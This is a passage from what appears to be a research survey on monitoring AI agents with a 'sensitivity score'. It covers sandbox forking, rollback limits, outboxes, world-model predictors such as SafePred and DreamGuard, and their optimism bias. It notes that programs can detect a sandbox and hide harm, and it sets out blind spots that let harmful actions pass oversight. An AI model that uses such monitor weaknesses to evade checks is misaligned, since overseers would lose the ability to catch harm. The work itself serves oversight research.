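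| Chip design | Copies | Separate, at start | Forked, at start | Separate, after edits | Forked, after edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2 | 9.1 GB | 5.8 GB | 9.9 GB | 6.8 GB |
| Small | 6 | 25.1 GB | 7.5 GB | 27.9 GB | 12.2 GB |
| Large | 2 | 17.1 GB | 10.6 GB | 20.5 GB | 15.5 GB |
| Large | 6 | 50.1 GB | 14.0 GB | 62.4 GB | 40.9 GB |

Forked copies save less memory as they diverge. With six copies of the large design, the saving fell from 72% to 34%. If the trend for the small design holds, eleven copies would need roughly 10 GB at the start and 19 GB after the edits. One-step rollouts should stay closer to 10 GB, because the copies have little time to diverge.

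### What a snapshot cannot copy or undo

A rollback does not undo anything outside the sandbox. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent buying one laptop for a school. The agent saves a checkpoint, gets the school's approval, chooses a supplier and authorises the payment. It then restores the checkpoint to look at another supplier. The restored workspace has no record of the approval or the payment, but both remain in effect. The agent may ask for approval again, or order from the second supplier and pay twice.

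Running alternatives multiplies any effects outside the sandbox. If the sandbox could reach the real refunds system, testing one refund against ten alternatives would pay out eleven refunds, ten of them deliberately wrong. The same applies to emails. A remote database also keeps its changes when the sandbox is rolled back, so the files on the server may no longer match the database.

Colleagues keep editing the live files while the overseer tests a copy. If the overseer then replaces the live files with the approved copy, those edits are lost, just as they can be when someone undoes an action.

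The results can also change because time passes between the sandbox run and the real one. A command that deletes logs older than 30 days may select different files if the real run happens after midnight. A single sandbox run can also miss harm that a program schedules for later, or avoids causing because it has detected the sandbox. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and neither of their benchmarks includes an attacker who exploits it.

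If the sandbox copies contain the agent's real passwords, an alternative can act on real accounts. If the overseer removes the passwords, every version fails at the login step, and all the outcomes look the same.

### Handling effects outside the sandbox

Each of the available remedies gives up some fidelity:

| Remedy | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Block the network | Everything that depends on an outside reply |
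| Imitate the service | Behaviour that the imitation's designer left out |
| Hold outgoing actions in a queue | The real service's response |
| Let the change happen, then reverse it | Actions with no reverse, and data that others are changing |
| Check formally whether a fork is allowed | The size of the effects |

**Blocking the network** is the safest option and Caper's default. Caper still records each attempted connection, but a command that needs a reply may stop at its first request. The original refund and all ten alternatives would then fail in the same way, so the sensitivity score would be zero. The overseer should treat a blocked connection as a missing outcome, not a harmless one. Downloads from approved sites can be exempt from the block, because the downloaded files stay in the sandbox and disappear with it.

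An **imitation service** lets the command continue. A simple version replays replies recorded for the original request, so it may have none for an edit that changes order 1042 to order 1043. A program that always answers "success" would accept a $500 refund that the real system would reject. To test alternatives, the imitation needs its own records and the real system's validation rules.

Hu and colleagues used simulated network services in SABER, and note that these can't show how a particular real service would behave. Their sandboxes also lack cloud permissions, multiple user accounts and long-running services. These gaps could make a sensitivity score too high, because real permissions would stop some slips that do damage in the sandbox, or too low, because the sandbox has no long-running service for a slip to crash.

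*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses **staged commits**. The agent's file changes go into a shadow copy, and its outgoing messages and requests wait in an outbox. Cordon checks the steps of the task together, then commits or discards them. This can reveal harm that no single step shows, such as an agent reading a log that contains a password, summarising it and posting the summary to a chat channel.

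Of 45 workflows designed to include a risk, Cordon stopped all 45 before they took effect, while defences modelled on existing tools stopped 14. Its developers built the workflows around the kinds of risk it checks for, so it may do less well on other kinds. Undoing a failed step took a median of 4 milliseconds.

An outbox suits the sensitivity score because the overseer can compare the requests held in it. One alternative might refund $500 instead of $50, and another might refund the wrong customer, but neither request has to leave the sandbox. However, the overseer doesn't learn whether the refunds system would have rejected them. The agent also can't continue realistically if its next step needs a confirmation number.

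To save time, Cordon leaves certain large directories out of its snapshots, including `.git`, which holds a project's history. In the `make clean` example, it would therefore detect the loss of the source code but might miss the loss of the history. It also can't detect what some plug-ins do, and it can't reverse an action after releasing it.

*PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) **reverses actions afterwards**. Its system sits between the agent and a remote database, saves the old values before each change, and writes them back during a rollback. It rejects any request it can't reverse. On 50 database tasks, this added about 3% to the total time.

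The method assumes that nobody else is changing the same data, which often isn't true of a company's shared records. It also doesn't let forked copies use a database that can only undo changes, so an overseer using one would have to test the alternatives one at a time. Some databases, such as Neon and Dolt, can create branches, which could give each alternative its own copy of the data.

Zheng and colleagues use **formal checking** to determine whether an agent can fork, restore or merge its work without breaking a rule. Their method doesn't copy or imitate anything. It uses a record of past actions, which the agent can't alter, to list every permitted way to finish the task, then removes any that could leave a required result out of reach. If none remain, it rejects the request and provides a proof.

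In the laptop example, the checker accounts for the approval the school has already given, so a restored agent reuses it instead of asking again. The checker can also find conflicts between plans that are each safe on their own. For a normal software release, an agent might need approval before deploying, while for an emergency release it deploys first and files a report later. Deploying first rules out the normal release, and waiting for approval rules out the emergency one, so the checker rejects a combined plan that has to keep both options open.

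This works only if every tool call goes through the trusted system and somebody has written down the rules. The checker tracks which actions the agent takes and in what order, but not how much damage they do. An overseer can use it to check whether a fork is allowed, but the score still requires a measure of outcomes.

An overseer can combine these methods, for example by copying the file system, branching the database and holding emails in an outbox. Some outside services offer no test version and no way to reverse a request. For those, the overseer can inspect the held request but has to predict what the service would do with it.

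## Predicting the outcome instead of running it

Suppose a support agent proposes a $50 refund through an outside payment company that offers no test version of its service. The overseer can hold the request and prepare ten edited versions of it, but can't send any of them to find out, for example, whether the company would reject a $500 refund on a $50 order or pay it. Emails and bank transfers raise the same problem because nobody can reliably take them back.

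In these cases, the overseer can use a world model to predict the outcomes, or a simpler predictor that returns only an estimate of risk. Either way, the sensitivity score keeps its form, with predicted outcomes *Ŷ* in place of measured ones:

*Ŝ* = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *w*<sub>*i*</sub> · *d*(*Ŷ*<sub>*i*</sub>, *Ŷ*<sub>0</sub>).

An error that affects every version equally cancels out. If the predictor overstates every refund by $5, the differences between the refunds stay the same. The score therefore depends on how well the predictor distinguishes one version from another, which it can do badly even if it is right about most actions.

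### Ways to build a predictor

ToolEmu, an early example from 2024, used a language model to simulate the result of each tool call so that testers could look for risky behaviour without running the tools. Wu and colleagues point out that a simulated result is what the model expects the call to do, which may differ from what the code does. WebDreamer, another early system, had GPT-4o describe the web page that each possible action would lead to, then used the descriptions to choose an action. It was meant to help agents finish tasks, not to keep them safe.

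The survey by Li and colleagues describes three ways to build a world model. A developer can prompt an existing language model, train one on recorded actions and results, or have one write a program that simulates the environment. Prompting needs no training data, but the model may lack information about how a particular company's service behaves. Trained models have predicted about 99% of single steps correctly in simple text-based environments, but they need far more data for open-ended ones such as shopping websites. A program works well for fixed rules, such as a refund limit, and people can inspect it.

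Li and colleagues also warn that a prediction can closely resemble the real result but miss the one detail that affects the next decision. For example, "refund issued to customer 1042" and "refund issued to customer 1043" differ by one character.

A simulator built from documentation alone imitates a remote service poorly. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared simulated versions of 14 tools from Lark, an office platform, with 50 recorded interactions, half of which had failed. The simulator built only from documentation tended to return generic error messages. One that also used recorded behaviour reproduced the service's own error codes and formats, and its responses scored about three times as high on similarity to the real ones. Generic errors would be especially misleading when comparing nearby plans, because a $50 refund and a $500 refund would appear to have the same outcome.

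The simulator in *Firefly* (2026) avoids inventing responses by returning a recorded output if the agent's call means the same as a recorded call, and an explicit error otherwise. An overseer testing alternatives would get many of these errors, and should count them as missing outcomes. *Gecko* (2026) checks a call's arguments before generating a response. If these checks match the real service's rules, they could separate mistakes the service would reject from mistakes it would accept.

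### SafePred: predictions in words

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SafePred*, use a language model to predict the consequences of actions by agents that operate a computer through its screen. The system works as follows:

1. A language model turns an organisation's safety documents into a list of rules.
2. At each step, the agent proposes one or more candidate actions.
3. For each candidate, the world model receives a text version of the screen, the action, the user's task, the rules, the agent's recent steps and its current plan.
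4. The world model predicts the immediate change on the screen and the longer-term effect on the task, such as an obstacle that nobody could remove later.
5. It lists the rules the action would break, and a fixed formula converts the list into a risk score.
6. The agent chooses among the candidates at or below a risk threshold. If there are none, it receives an explanation, revises its plan and tries again.

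In one case, an agent setting up a project tried to change the computer's main Python version. This would have got the project running but broken system tools that relied on the old version. Chen and colleagues also mention that cleaning up logs can make a later audit impossible. In the disk example, a count of lost files would include the deleted logs but not this effect on audits.

SafePred predicts the long-term effect in a single step instead of simulating each future screen. Its developers consider long simulations unreliable because errors build up and an attacker may intervene at any point.

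The SafePred paper reports safety rates above 97.6% on two benchmarks. On one of these, agents also completed tasks 21.4% better than with safeguards that judge only the current action. In a later comparison by the developers of DreamGuard, a competing system, SafePred intervened in only 15% to 38% of unsafe runs on four other benchmarks. DreamGuard's developers may not have found the best settings for SafePred, but the gap suggests that the original results don't carry over easily to other tasks.

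SafePred needs written rules but no labelled failures, and it already compares several candidates. An overseer could therefore give it the proposed action and its nearby alternatives. But each call took between 7 and 19 seconds in the DreamGuard comparison. At 7.7 seconds each, eleven predictions in sequence would take about 85 seconds. Running eleven short commands in Caper's sandbox would take roughly 15 seconds by the earlier estimate, so prediction isn't necessarily faster.

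### DreamGuard: predictions in numbers

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) saves time by not writing the predictions in words. Its system summarises the run so far in a latent state, a fixed-length set of numbers that a small neural network updates at each step, so it doesn't have to read a longer history as the run continues, as a language model would.

When the agent proposes an action, the network combines it with the latent state and predicts the latent state that would follow. DreamGuard uses this prediction to estimate both the risk that the action does harm immediately (*p*<sub>now</sub>) and the risk that the run is heading towards harm. The steps towards harm could each look routine, for example if an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a shared folder and later creates a public link to it.

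Because early signs of trouble are weak, DreamGuard calculates two averages of the second risk. One, *p*<sub>long</sub>, gives gradually less weight to older steps, and the other, *p*<sub>recent</sub>, covers only the latest few. It then combines them with the immediate risk using a "noisy-or" rule, which in its usual form is

*R* = 1 − (1 − *w*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>now</sub>)(1 − *w*<sub>2</sub>*p*<sub>long</sub>)(1 − *w*<sub>3</sub>*p*<sub>recent</sub>).

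If the weights are all 1 and the three risks are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the combined score is 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.79. Several moderate warnings can therefore stop an action even if none would alone. DreamGuard blocks the action if the immediate risk is above one threshold, holds it if the combined score is above another, and otherwise lets it run. The developers set both thresholds using safe runs, to limit false alarms.

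Lin and colleagues trained DreamGuard on one benchmark, SafetyDrift, and tested it on held-out runs from that benchmark and on three others:

| Benchmark | Unsafe runs stopped | Safe runs stopped | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% | 96.4% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% | 74.9% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% | 82.1% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% | 82.9% |

F1 is high only if a detector finds most unsafe runs and most of its alarms are correct. DreamGuard took 25 milliseconds per call on average, but it was less accurate on the benchmarks it had not trained on. It stopped nearly 30% of safe runs on AgentDojo.

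DreamGuard also needs failure labels. A language model suggested which steps were hazardous, and two people reviewed the suggestions. When the team left out the training stage that uses these labels, the system stopped 64.1% of the unsafe ASSE-Security runs instead of 77.2%. The share it stopped before the first hazardous step fell from 34.8% to 9.8%.

At DreamGuard's speed, an overseer could score an action and ten alternatives in about 0.3 seconds. But the scores would show differences in estimated risk, not in files or money. Nobody appears to have tested whether the estimate responds correctly to small edits to an action.

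### Predicted effects and observed effects

The most direct comparison of prediction and execution comes from Caper, the system that runs each command in a sandbox before deciding whether to allow it. Wu and colleagues replaced its report of observed effects with a prediction. A language model read the command and the files it referred to, following references up to three levels deep and reading at most 16 files. The same approver then decided whether to allow the command. The test used YoloFS-Ext, in which each of 102 dangerous tasks has a safe twin:

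| What the approver received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Prediction led to harm in four tasks and observation in eight, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But prediction raised far more false alarms, blocking 63 twins compared with one for observation.

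Part of the explanation is that the predictor couldn't read compiled programs. When a tool is compiled, the predictor receives the same input for a dangerous task and its safe twin, so a consistent approver must block both or allow both. If the approver blocks such commands at random with probability *q*, it will allow a share 1 − *q* of the dangerous ones and block a share *q* of the safe ones. These two error rates always add up to 100%, so a stricter approver lowers the first only by raising the second equally. In the test, the approver blocked all 24 safe twins with compiled tools, and none of the matching dangerous tasks ended in harm.

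This doesn't explain all the false alarms, because the approver also blocked half of the 78 twins whose tools were readable scripts, where the predictor could usually have found the difference by reading the code. Wu and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the uncertainty left by a prediction. Even a correct prediction may leave the approver in doubt, whereas an observed result shows what the command did in that run.

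The sensitivity score has the same limitation. Suppose one payment company rejects refunds larger than the order and another pays them, but their documentation is identical and doesn't cover this. A predictor that relies on the documentation will predict the same outcomes for both companies, so their scores will also be the same. The overseer needs more information about the services, such as records of past refunds, because more edits or a better formula won't help.

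### Changes are hard to predict

Even with complete information, a predictor can miss changes that a tool call makes. In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models the full state of a simulated system, a tool call and the tool's source code. The models had to predict the tool's reply and every change to the state. The benchmark has 400 calls in 167 systems, such as one that manages mutual funds. The team ran the code to get the correct answers.

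The models predicted the state correctly at least 99% of the time when a call changed nothing, but got the complete new state right only 10% to 23% of the time when a call changed something. Accuracy ranged from 36% to 72% for calls that made one change, but was 4% or less for calls that made five. For larger changes, many of the wrong predictions were that nothing had changed. An overseer using such a predictor could get a score of zero just because the predictor missed the effects of every version.

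A model can predict a tool's reply correctly and still get the resulting state wrong. For four of the models, 50% to 64% of the wrong state predictions on calls with three or more changes came with a fully correct reply. An overseer who compared only replies, such as "refund issued", would miss these errors.

The test is strict, since one wrong timestamp counts as a failure even though no predictor could know the exact time in advance. The models answered without extended reasoning, and newer ones have since replaced several of them, so current predictors may do considerably better. Liu and colleagues also trained a small model for the task. It got 45.3% of all calls right, compared with 42.3% for the best of the seven.

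### Looking several steps ahead

Some harm appears only several actions later, so *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests how far ahead predictors can identify risks. It uses recorded runs from two environments: HarnessAudit, which has office-style workflows with rules about permissions and private information, and IS-Bench, which has simulated household tasks such as pouring water near a power strip.

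The study covered seven prediction models, five in each environment:

| Prediction model | HarnessAudit | IS-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Yes | No |
| Qwen-AgentWorld | Yes | No |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | No | Yes |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | No | Yes |

Each model received the history of a run and a proposed action, then predicted whether that action, or one a set number of steps later, would break a safety rule. Predictions went as far as the sixth action in HarnessAudit and the third in IS-Bench, counting the proposed action as the first. The team also varied how much of the safety policy the model received and whether it predicted the later risk directly or worked through the steps in between.

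The main measure was risk recall, the share of risky actions that the model identified. For several models, recall dropped sharply after the first action, while overall accuracy stayed fairly steady. Accuracy can stay high even when a model misses risks, because most actions are safe. If 5 actions in 100 are risky, a predictor that labels every action safe has 95% accuracy but zero recall.

The decline had exceptions. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to simulate agents' environments, kept a fairly stable recall when predicting directly, and some of the household results recovered at the third action. Later predictions are also harder because the model has to guess what the agent will do next, as well as how the environment will respond. An overseer can avoid guessing the agent's next action by predicting only the immediate outcome of each alternative, but this has the same drawback as one-step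 rollouts.

Zhao and colleagues also measured how much checking every eligible action before it ran increased token use. In HarnessAudit, average use per task rose from about 135,000 tokens to 850,000, or 6.31 times the baseline. In IS-Bench, it rose from about 45,000 to 141,000, or 3.15 times. These totals include the agent's attempts to revise blocked actions.

If predictions account for most of the extra tokens, predicting the outcomes of ten alternatives as well as each planned action would bring the HarnessAudit total to roughly 8 million tokens per task. Testing only mutating actions would reduce this total, as would predicting all eleven outcomes in one request, although each prediction might then be less thorough.

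### Predicting success for every action

For the sensitivity score, a world model's most serious error is to predict much the same outcome whatever the agent does. If the model predicts success for good and bad actions alike, *Ŷ*<sub>*i*</sub> is almost equal to *Ŷ*<sub>0</sub> for every alternative, and every plan looks insensitive. A high score prompts somebody to review the action, but this error gives low scores to the actions that need review.

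The clearest evidence comes from robots. *MiraBench* (2026) describes a model that generates video predicting the results of a robot arm's movements. In one recorded attempt, the arm failed to lift a milk carton. Given the same movements, the model produced a convincing video of the arm lifting it. *MiraBench* attributes this "optimism bias" to training data in which most attempts succeed.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, studied the problem more closely. They call a model failure-insensitive if its predictions don't distinguish actions that succeed from actions that fail when both start from the same situation. For models that give each action sequence a value, with higher values indicating success, they measure the average gap

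Δ<sub>SF</sub> = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> [*V*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>, *a*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>+</sup>) − *V*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>, *a*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>−</sup>)],

where *x*<sub>*i*</sub> is the starting situation, *a*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>+</sup> a sequence that succeeds, *a*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>−</sup> one that fails, and *N* the number of pairs. A model that ignores the action has a gap of zero.

On one set of simulated tasks, a published model had a gap of only 0.002. The team then repaired it with a method called CureWM:

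1. Take a recording of a robot completing a task.
2. Keep its actions up to a chosen moment, then alter them, for example by loosening the grip or releasing the object early. Make several versions, from mild to severe.
3. Run every version and record whether it succeeds.
4. Train the model further on both the failures and the successes, along with its original data.

| Measure | Published model | After repair |
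|---|---|---|
| Average value of successful actions | 0.603 | 0.582 |
| Average value of failing actions | 0.601 | 0.300 |
| Gap | 0.002 | 0.282 |
| Failing actions rated as successes | 79% | 30% |
| Successful actions rated as failures | 31% | 38% |
| AUROC | 0.497 | 0.743 |

AUROC is the chance that the model gives a random successful action a higher value than a random failing one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The repair helped considerably but also increased false alarms. The table shows the best of four repaired models. On average, the four still rated 38% of failing actions as successes.

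In tests on a physical robot arm, the model made success-like predictions for 10 of 30 failing sequences, compared with 27 of 30 for a model given the same amount of extra training but only on successful recordings. The tests covered one task on one robot, and Xu and colleagues did not show that better predictions led to better control.

When the team labelled every altered sequence as a failure, including those that still succeeded, the average value of successful actions fell to 0.147 and the gap was only 0.103. The model now rated good actions lower as well as bad ones. On another set of tasks, even the published model rated just 2.5% of failures as successes, but it also rated nearly all the successes as failures. A predictor that always predicts failure also gives a sensitivity score of zero.

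Xu and colleagues give a mathematical reason why a model trained on ordinary records may not learn to distinguish actions. If the training data contain only one action, π(*x*), for each situation *x*, then any predictor *f*(*x*, *a*) can be replaced by *h*(*x*) = *f*(*x*, π(*x*)), which ignores the proposed action and fits the data equally well. A model can therefore fit the data without learning what a different action would have done. Server logs have the same gap, since they record the command somebody ran but not what would have happened with the end of its path left off.

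We can only infer that software predictors have the same weakness. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about what commands do, and most would probably predict different results for deleting a log directory and deleting a whole application. They may do worse on a company's private tools, which are unlikely to appear in their training data. The missed changes in EnvSimBench would affect the score similarly, but that benchmark doesn't compare good and bad actions from the same state.

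Some evidence also suggests that language models predict outcomes too optimistically. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) used them to simulate the board game Diplomacy, where all players move at once. When the models didn't know the other players' moves, plans looked more successful in the simulation than when replayed in the real game engine. Using a model to choose among possible moves helped mainly when it was told what the other players would do. Colleagues and customers also change a company's systems, and the predictor can't observe their actions.

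### Combining execution and prediction

The evidence favours executing whatever the overseer can copy and predicting only the rest. *SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026), a system for training coding agents, executes file searches and edits in a simple sandbox, because these take few resources to run and a language model might invent files that don't exist. It uses a trained model to predict the output of programs and tests, which would otherwise need a separate software environment for each project.

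An overseer should use a different rule for deciding when to predict a program's results and when to run it. Sun and colleagues predict results to save resources, but a program can hide the effects an overseer is looking for, as Caper's tests showed. Sun and colleagues' predictor also receives a correct solution to the coding task as a reference, which an overseer wouldn't have.

For the refund, an outbox already gives the overseer the exact customer and amount for every alternative, so the predictor only has to predict whether the payment company would accept the request. The report should show which outcomes the overseer measured, which it predicted, and which remain unknown.

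Before relying on the predictor, the overseer should test it on pairs of actions whose outcomes are known to differ:

1. Collect pairs that start from the same state. For file commands, the sandbox can supply them, such as deleting the old logs and deleting the whole application. For the payment company, past records might contain one refund it paid and a larger one it rejected.
2. Add pairs that have the same outcome, such as two spellings of one command, to catch a predictor that reacts to any change in the text.
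3. Have the predictor assess each action without access to the recorded results.
4. Count how many of the differing pairs it separates in the right direction, and how many of the matching pairs it wrongly separates.

This test needs known outcomes but no failure labels, because nobody has to decide whether an outcome was harmful. It also needs a reasonable number of pairs. If the predictor correctly separates 45 of 50 pairs, its true success rate could plausibly be from 79% to 96%.

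The pairs should come from the service in question, since a predictor that is accurate about file deletions may be wrong about a payment company's refund limits. If the predictor fails on these pairs and the overseer can copy the tool, retraining the predictor on more sandbox results could help. If nobody can copy the service, the overseer should treat a predicted score of zero as a missing result.

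## Does sensitivity pick out harmful actions?

No published study appears to have tested the sensitivity score on software agents. A direct test would check whether harmful actions get the highest scores. A few studies have done parts of this test for other reasons.

The closest evidence is a side experiment in *Dream2Discern* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly about a model that reads the record of an unfinished run and predicts whether it will fail. The team took 128 runs of agents solving mathematics and coding problems and picked one action in each. A language model then tried four times to write an alternative to that action, using the same tool and format. The team replayed each run up to the chosen action, substituted each alternative, and had a language model finish the task. This gave 326 continuations with checkable results. Among the continuations of runs that had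 originally failed, 85.7% succeeded.

The edits may account for little of the improvement, since the team describes no reruns with the original action. In ReplayRCA, these placebo replays rescued more than a quarter of failed runs. The team didn't calculate a score for each action because the experiment was meant to test whether an edited run keeps its old label.

Other studies replace actions to produce training data. *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* (2026) swaps in an expert's action and keeps the steps where this turns a failure into a success. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* gives an example in which a coding agent reads a test file, finds the number it needs to change, and fixes the bug. In the alternative run, the agent opens the documentation instead and fails. According to the paper, one such pair doesn't prove that the action caused the difference. Both methods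 require knowing whether the task succeeded. The example also shows why a large effect isn't a sign of harm, since the action that seemed to matter was a good one that only read a file.

*From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) measures the effect of an intervention at every step of an agent's run, again using the benchmark's own marks. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) changes the tool descriptions, the user's request, the tool's output or the running conditions, so it needs no replacement actions.

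### Mistakes in mutating actions

The best evidence that some actions matter far more than others comes from *SABER: Small Actions, Big Errors* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025). They analysed runs from τ-Bench, in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop or an airline. Their safeguard, also called SABER, is unrelated to the SABER benchmark.

For each run, they counted the mutating actions, such as refunds and cancellations, and the actions that only gathered information. They compared both counts with those of a successful reference run for the same task. If the reference run had two mutating actions and another run had three, the deviation was 1. They then fitted a logistic regression,

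log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub>*d*<sub>mut</sub> + β<sub>2</sub>*d*<sub>read</sub>,

where *p* is the chance of success and the two *d*s are the deviations in mutating and information-gathering actions. Each extra mutating deviation multiplies the odds of success by *e* to the power β<sub>1</sub>.

| Model | Tasks | Fall in odds per mutating deviation | Fall in odds per reading deviation |
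|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 65% | 1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | Retail | 55% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Retail | 92% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 87% | 4% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | Airline | 91% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Airline | 96% | 19% |

(The paper's introduction swaps the retail and airline ranges. The figures here follow its table of results.)

A percentage fall in odds corresponds to a smaller percentage fall in probability. If a run has an 80% chance of success, its odds are 4 to 1. A 65% fall takes the odds to 1.4 to 1, which is a 58% chance, and a 96% fall leaves a 14% chance. The reading deviations had much smaller effects, and chance could explain the effects in three of the six rows.

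These results support testing mutating actions first, but they provide little evidence about the sensitivity score. The team made no edits, and the method needs a finished run and a successful run to compare it with. It also ignores arguments, so it misses the kind of mistake an edit rule would imitate. For example, an agent that refunds the wrong customer makes the same number of refunds as one that refunds the right customer, so its deviation is zero.

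The benchmark's scoring probably exaggerates the contrast too. τ-Bench determines success largely by comparing the final database with the correct one. An extra write will usually make the two differ, while an extra lookup can't change the database.

The study does show that a simple rule, asking the user to confirm every mutating action, can work well. These actions made up only 14% to 18% of all steps. With another language model playing the user, confirmation raised Qwen3-Thinking's success rate from 58.0% to 68.7% on a corrected version of the airline tasks and from 66.9% to 80.5% on the retail tasks. Any sensitivity score has to improve on this rule, which takes almost no effort to apply.

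### Disturbing the model instead of the action

A second group of studies alters a model's internals slightly and measures how much its output changes. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026) does this with robot policies, which turn camera images and an instruction into arm movements. Lee and Har made four copies of a policy with small random changes to its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Their system predicts failure when the next actions produced by the original and the copies differ too much.

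The test covered 6,000 simulated attempts in which the objects, their positions or the surroundings differed from those in training. Using altered copies of the policy gave an average AUROC of 0.866, compared with 0.814 for drawing several samples from the unaltered policy. The altered copies did better in all 12 sets of tasks.

The method sets its alarm threshold from successful runs alone, but Lee and Har used labelled runs to choose how strongly to alter the weights. For a physical robot, they tried five strengths on 20 successful and 10 failed attempts. AUROC was 0.75 at a strength of 0.1 and fell to 0.40, worse than guessing, at 0.3. An overseer must similarly choose how far to change a refund, and without labelled failures might not notice that the edits are too large. In the final test on the robot, where the cup was a new colour, the method reached an AUROC of 0.862, while a detector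 that measured only how unfamiliar the situation was reached 0.948.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) used no failure labels in *Accelerating VLA Inference with Perturbation Informed Execution*. Their robot policies turn random noise into a series of movements. They measured sensitivity by altering the noise slightly and dividing the change in each movement by the size of the alteration. When they picked the least sensitive of three candidate series, the policy could plan about 1.9 movements at a time with roughly the error of planning one. They aimed to save computing time and measured error as distance from a recorded movement, so the result doesn't show whether sensitive movements are more likely to be harmful.

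In *Dream2Discern*, Zhang and colleagues disturbed the failure predictor in eight ways and recorded how much its score for each partial run changed. They sorted 2,820 partial runs into five equal groups by the average change. The predictor was wrong about 4.4% of the runs in the least sensitive group and 51.1% of those in the most sensitive group.

This difference is large, but the predictor made these errors, and they include false alarms about runs that went well, so a sensitive run is not necessarily a failing one. Uncertainty may also explain part of the pattern, because a predictor's score changes most easily when it is near the middle of its range.

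The team also used labelled runs to build the disturbances, designing each one to increase the predictor's errors on a batch of 16 partial runs that ended in success and 16 that ended in failure. In a separate comparison, random disturbances of about the same size hardly affected the errors, and a check without labels could use only random ones.

All of these methods estimate how likely a model is to be wrong, whereas the sensitivity score estimates how much a mistake would matter, so their success can't confirm that the score works. Multiplying the two estimates might give the expected loss, though. In the CASEL simulation, average harm was 0.184 when Zhang and colleagues ranked tool calls by the chance of failure, 0.136 when they ranked them by the size of the consequences, and 0.120 when they ranked them by the product of the two.

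### Four combinations of sensitivity and harm

An action can be sensitive without being harmful, and harmful without being sensitive:

| Sensitivity | Outcome | Example | If the overseer relies on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Harmful | The agent refunds $500 instead of $50 | Correct warning |
| High | Harmless | The agent pays a large invoice to the right bank account | False alarm |
| Low | Harmful | The agent sends a confidential report to an outsider without approval | Missed harm |
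| Low | Harmless | The agent adds a comment to a draft | Correctly allowed |

The score misses mistakes shared by every version of the plan, such as working on the wrong server, because damage common to them all cancels out when the versions are compared.

The test can miss a forbidden action in the same way. In an example from *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents, a user asks an agent to send a confidential quarterly report to an external consultant and says that management has approved it, but the system has no record of that approval. The overseer could change the message, attach last quarter's report or pick another consultant, and every version would still give a confidential document to an outsider. The benchmark's safe alternative is to check the approval record and request permission, which would not appear in a list of typing slips.

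Adding "ask first" or "do nothing" to the list wouldn't solve this. The score would then be high because the outcome would change from one document shared to none, but it would be just as high for a report that management had approved.

False alarms arise because a lot of useful work has to be exact. A payment needs the right account number, and a change to a firewall needs the right address. Almost any edit to a correct payment would send the money somewhere else, so correct payments always get a high score. The Beamrider result doesn't settle how common false alarms are, because it only counts the losses that followed a low safety margin and leaves out the low margins that didn't lead to a loss.

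### What the alternatives add to one observed run

Defenders of the score can reply that it measures exposure to error, and that the overseer should also check what the action itself does. Wu and colleagues built such a check in Caper. Zhao and colleagues describe another, which runs the proposed action in a copy of the current state and applies safety rules to the result. In their example, a test run of an unredacted document reveals the disclosure, and the check then tests the agent's revised draft too.

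The reply is correct but incomplete. The action's own result shows damage that every edit would cause too, and a check that takes approvals into account could also stop the confidential report.

However, the observed run also makes much of the score redundant, because any slip the agent made is already in the command the overseer sees. In the disk example, most of the score came from one alternative, in which the command deletes the application. If the sandbox shows that the actual command removes only the old logs, then the agent didn't make that mistake.

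The alternatives are more useful when the observed result looks normal either way. Suppose a user wants a refund for order 1043 and the agent enters 1042. The sandbox shows an ordinary $50 refund. Let *p*<sub>*i*</sub> be the chance that the user actually needed alternative *i*, and let *q* be the sum of these chances, which is the chance that the agent has slipped to a neighbouring action. The expected distance between what the agent is about to do and what it should do is

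Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *p*<sub>*i*</sub> · *d*(*Y*<sub>*i*</sub>, *Y*<sub>0</sub>) = *q* · *S*,

provided the weights in *S* are *w*<sub>*i*</sub> = *p*<sub>*i*</sub> / *q*. This gives the two-sided score a clear meaning: it is the expected size of the error if there is one. (Here the distance has to compare individual records, not totals.)

The score can't show whether the agent has made a mistake, because the calculation never uses the user's request. A refund for order 1042 gets the same score whether the user asked for 1042 or 1043. A person or another program has to compare the action with the request, and the score can only help decide which actions to check.

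A sensitivity score also has to improve on simpler rules. Nearly every refund depends on the order number in the same way, so a company could simply require a check of that number every time. The score would be useful if it distinguished between actions that use the same tool, such as deleting files next to a live application and deleting them in an isolated temporary folder.

### Permission is a separate question

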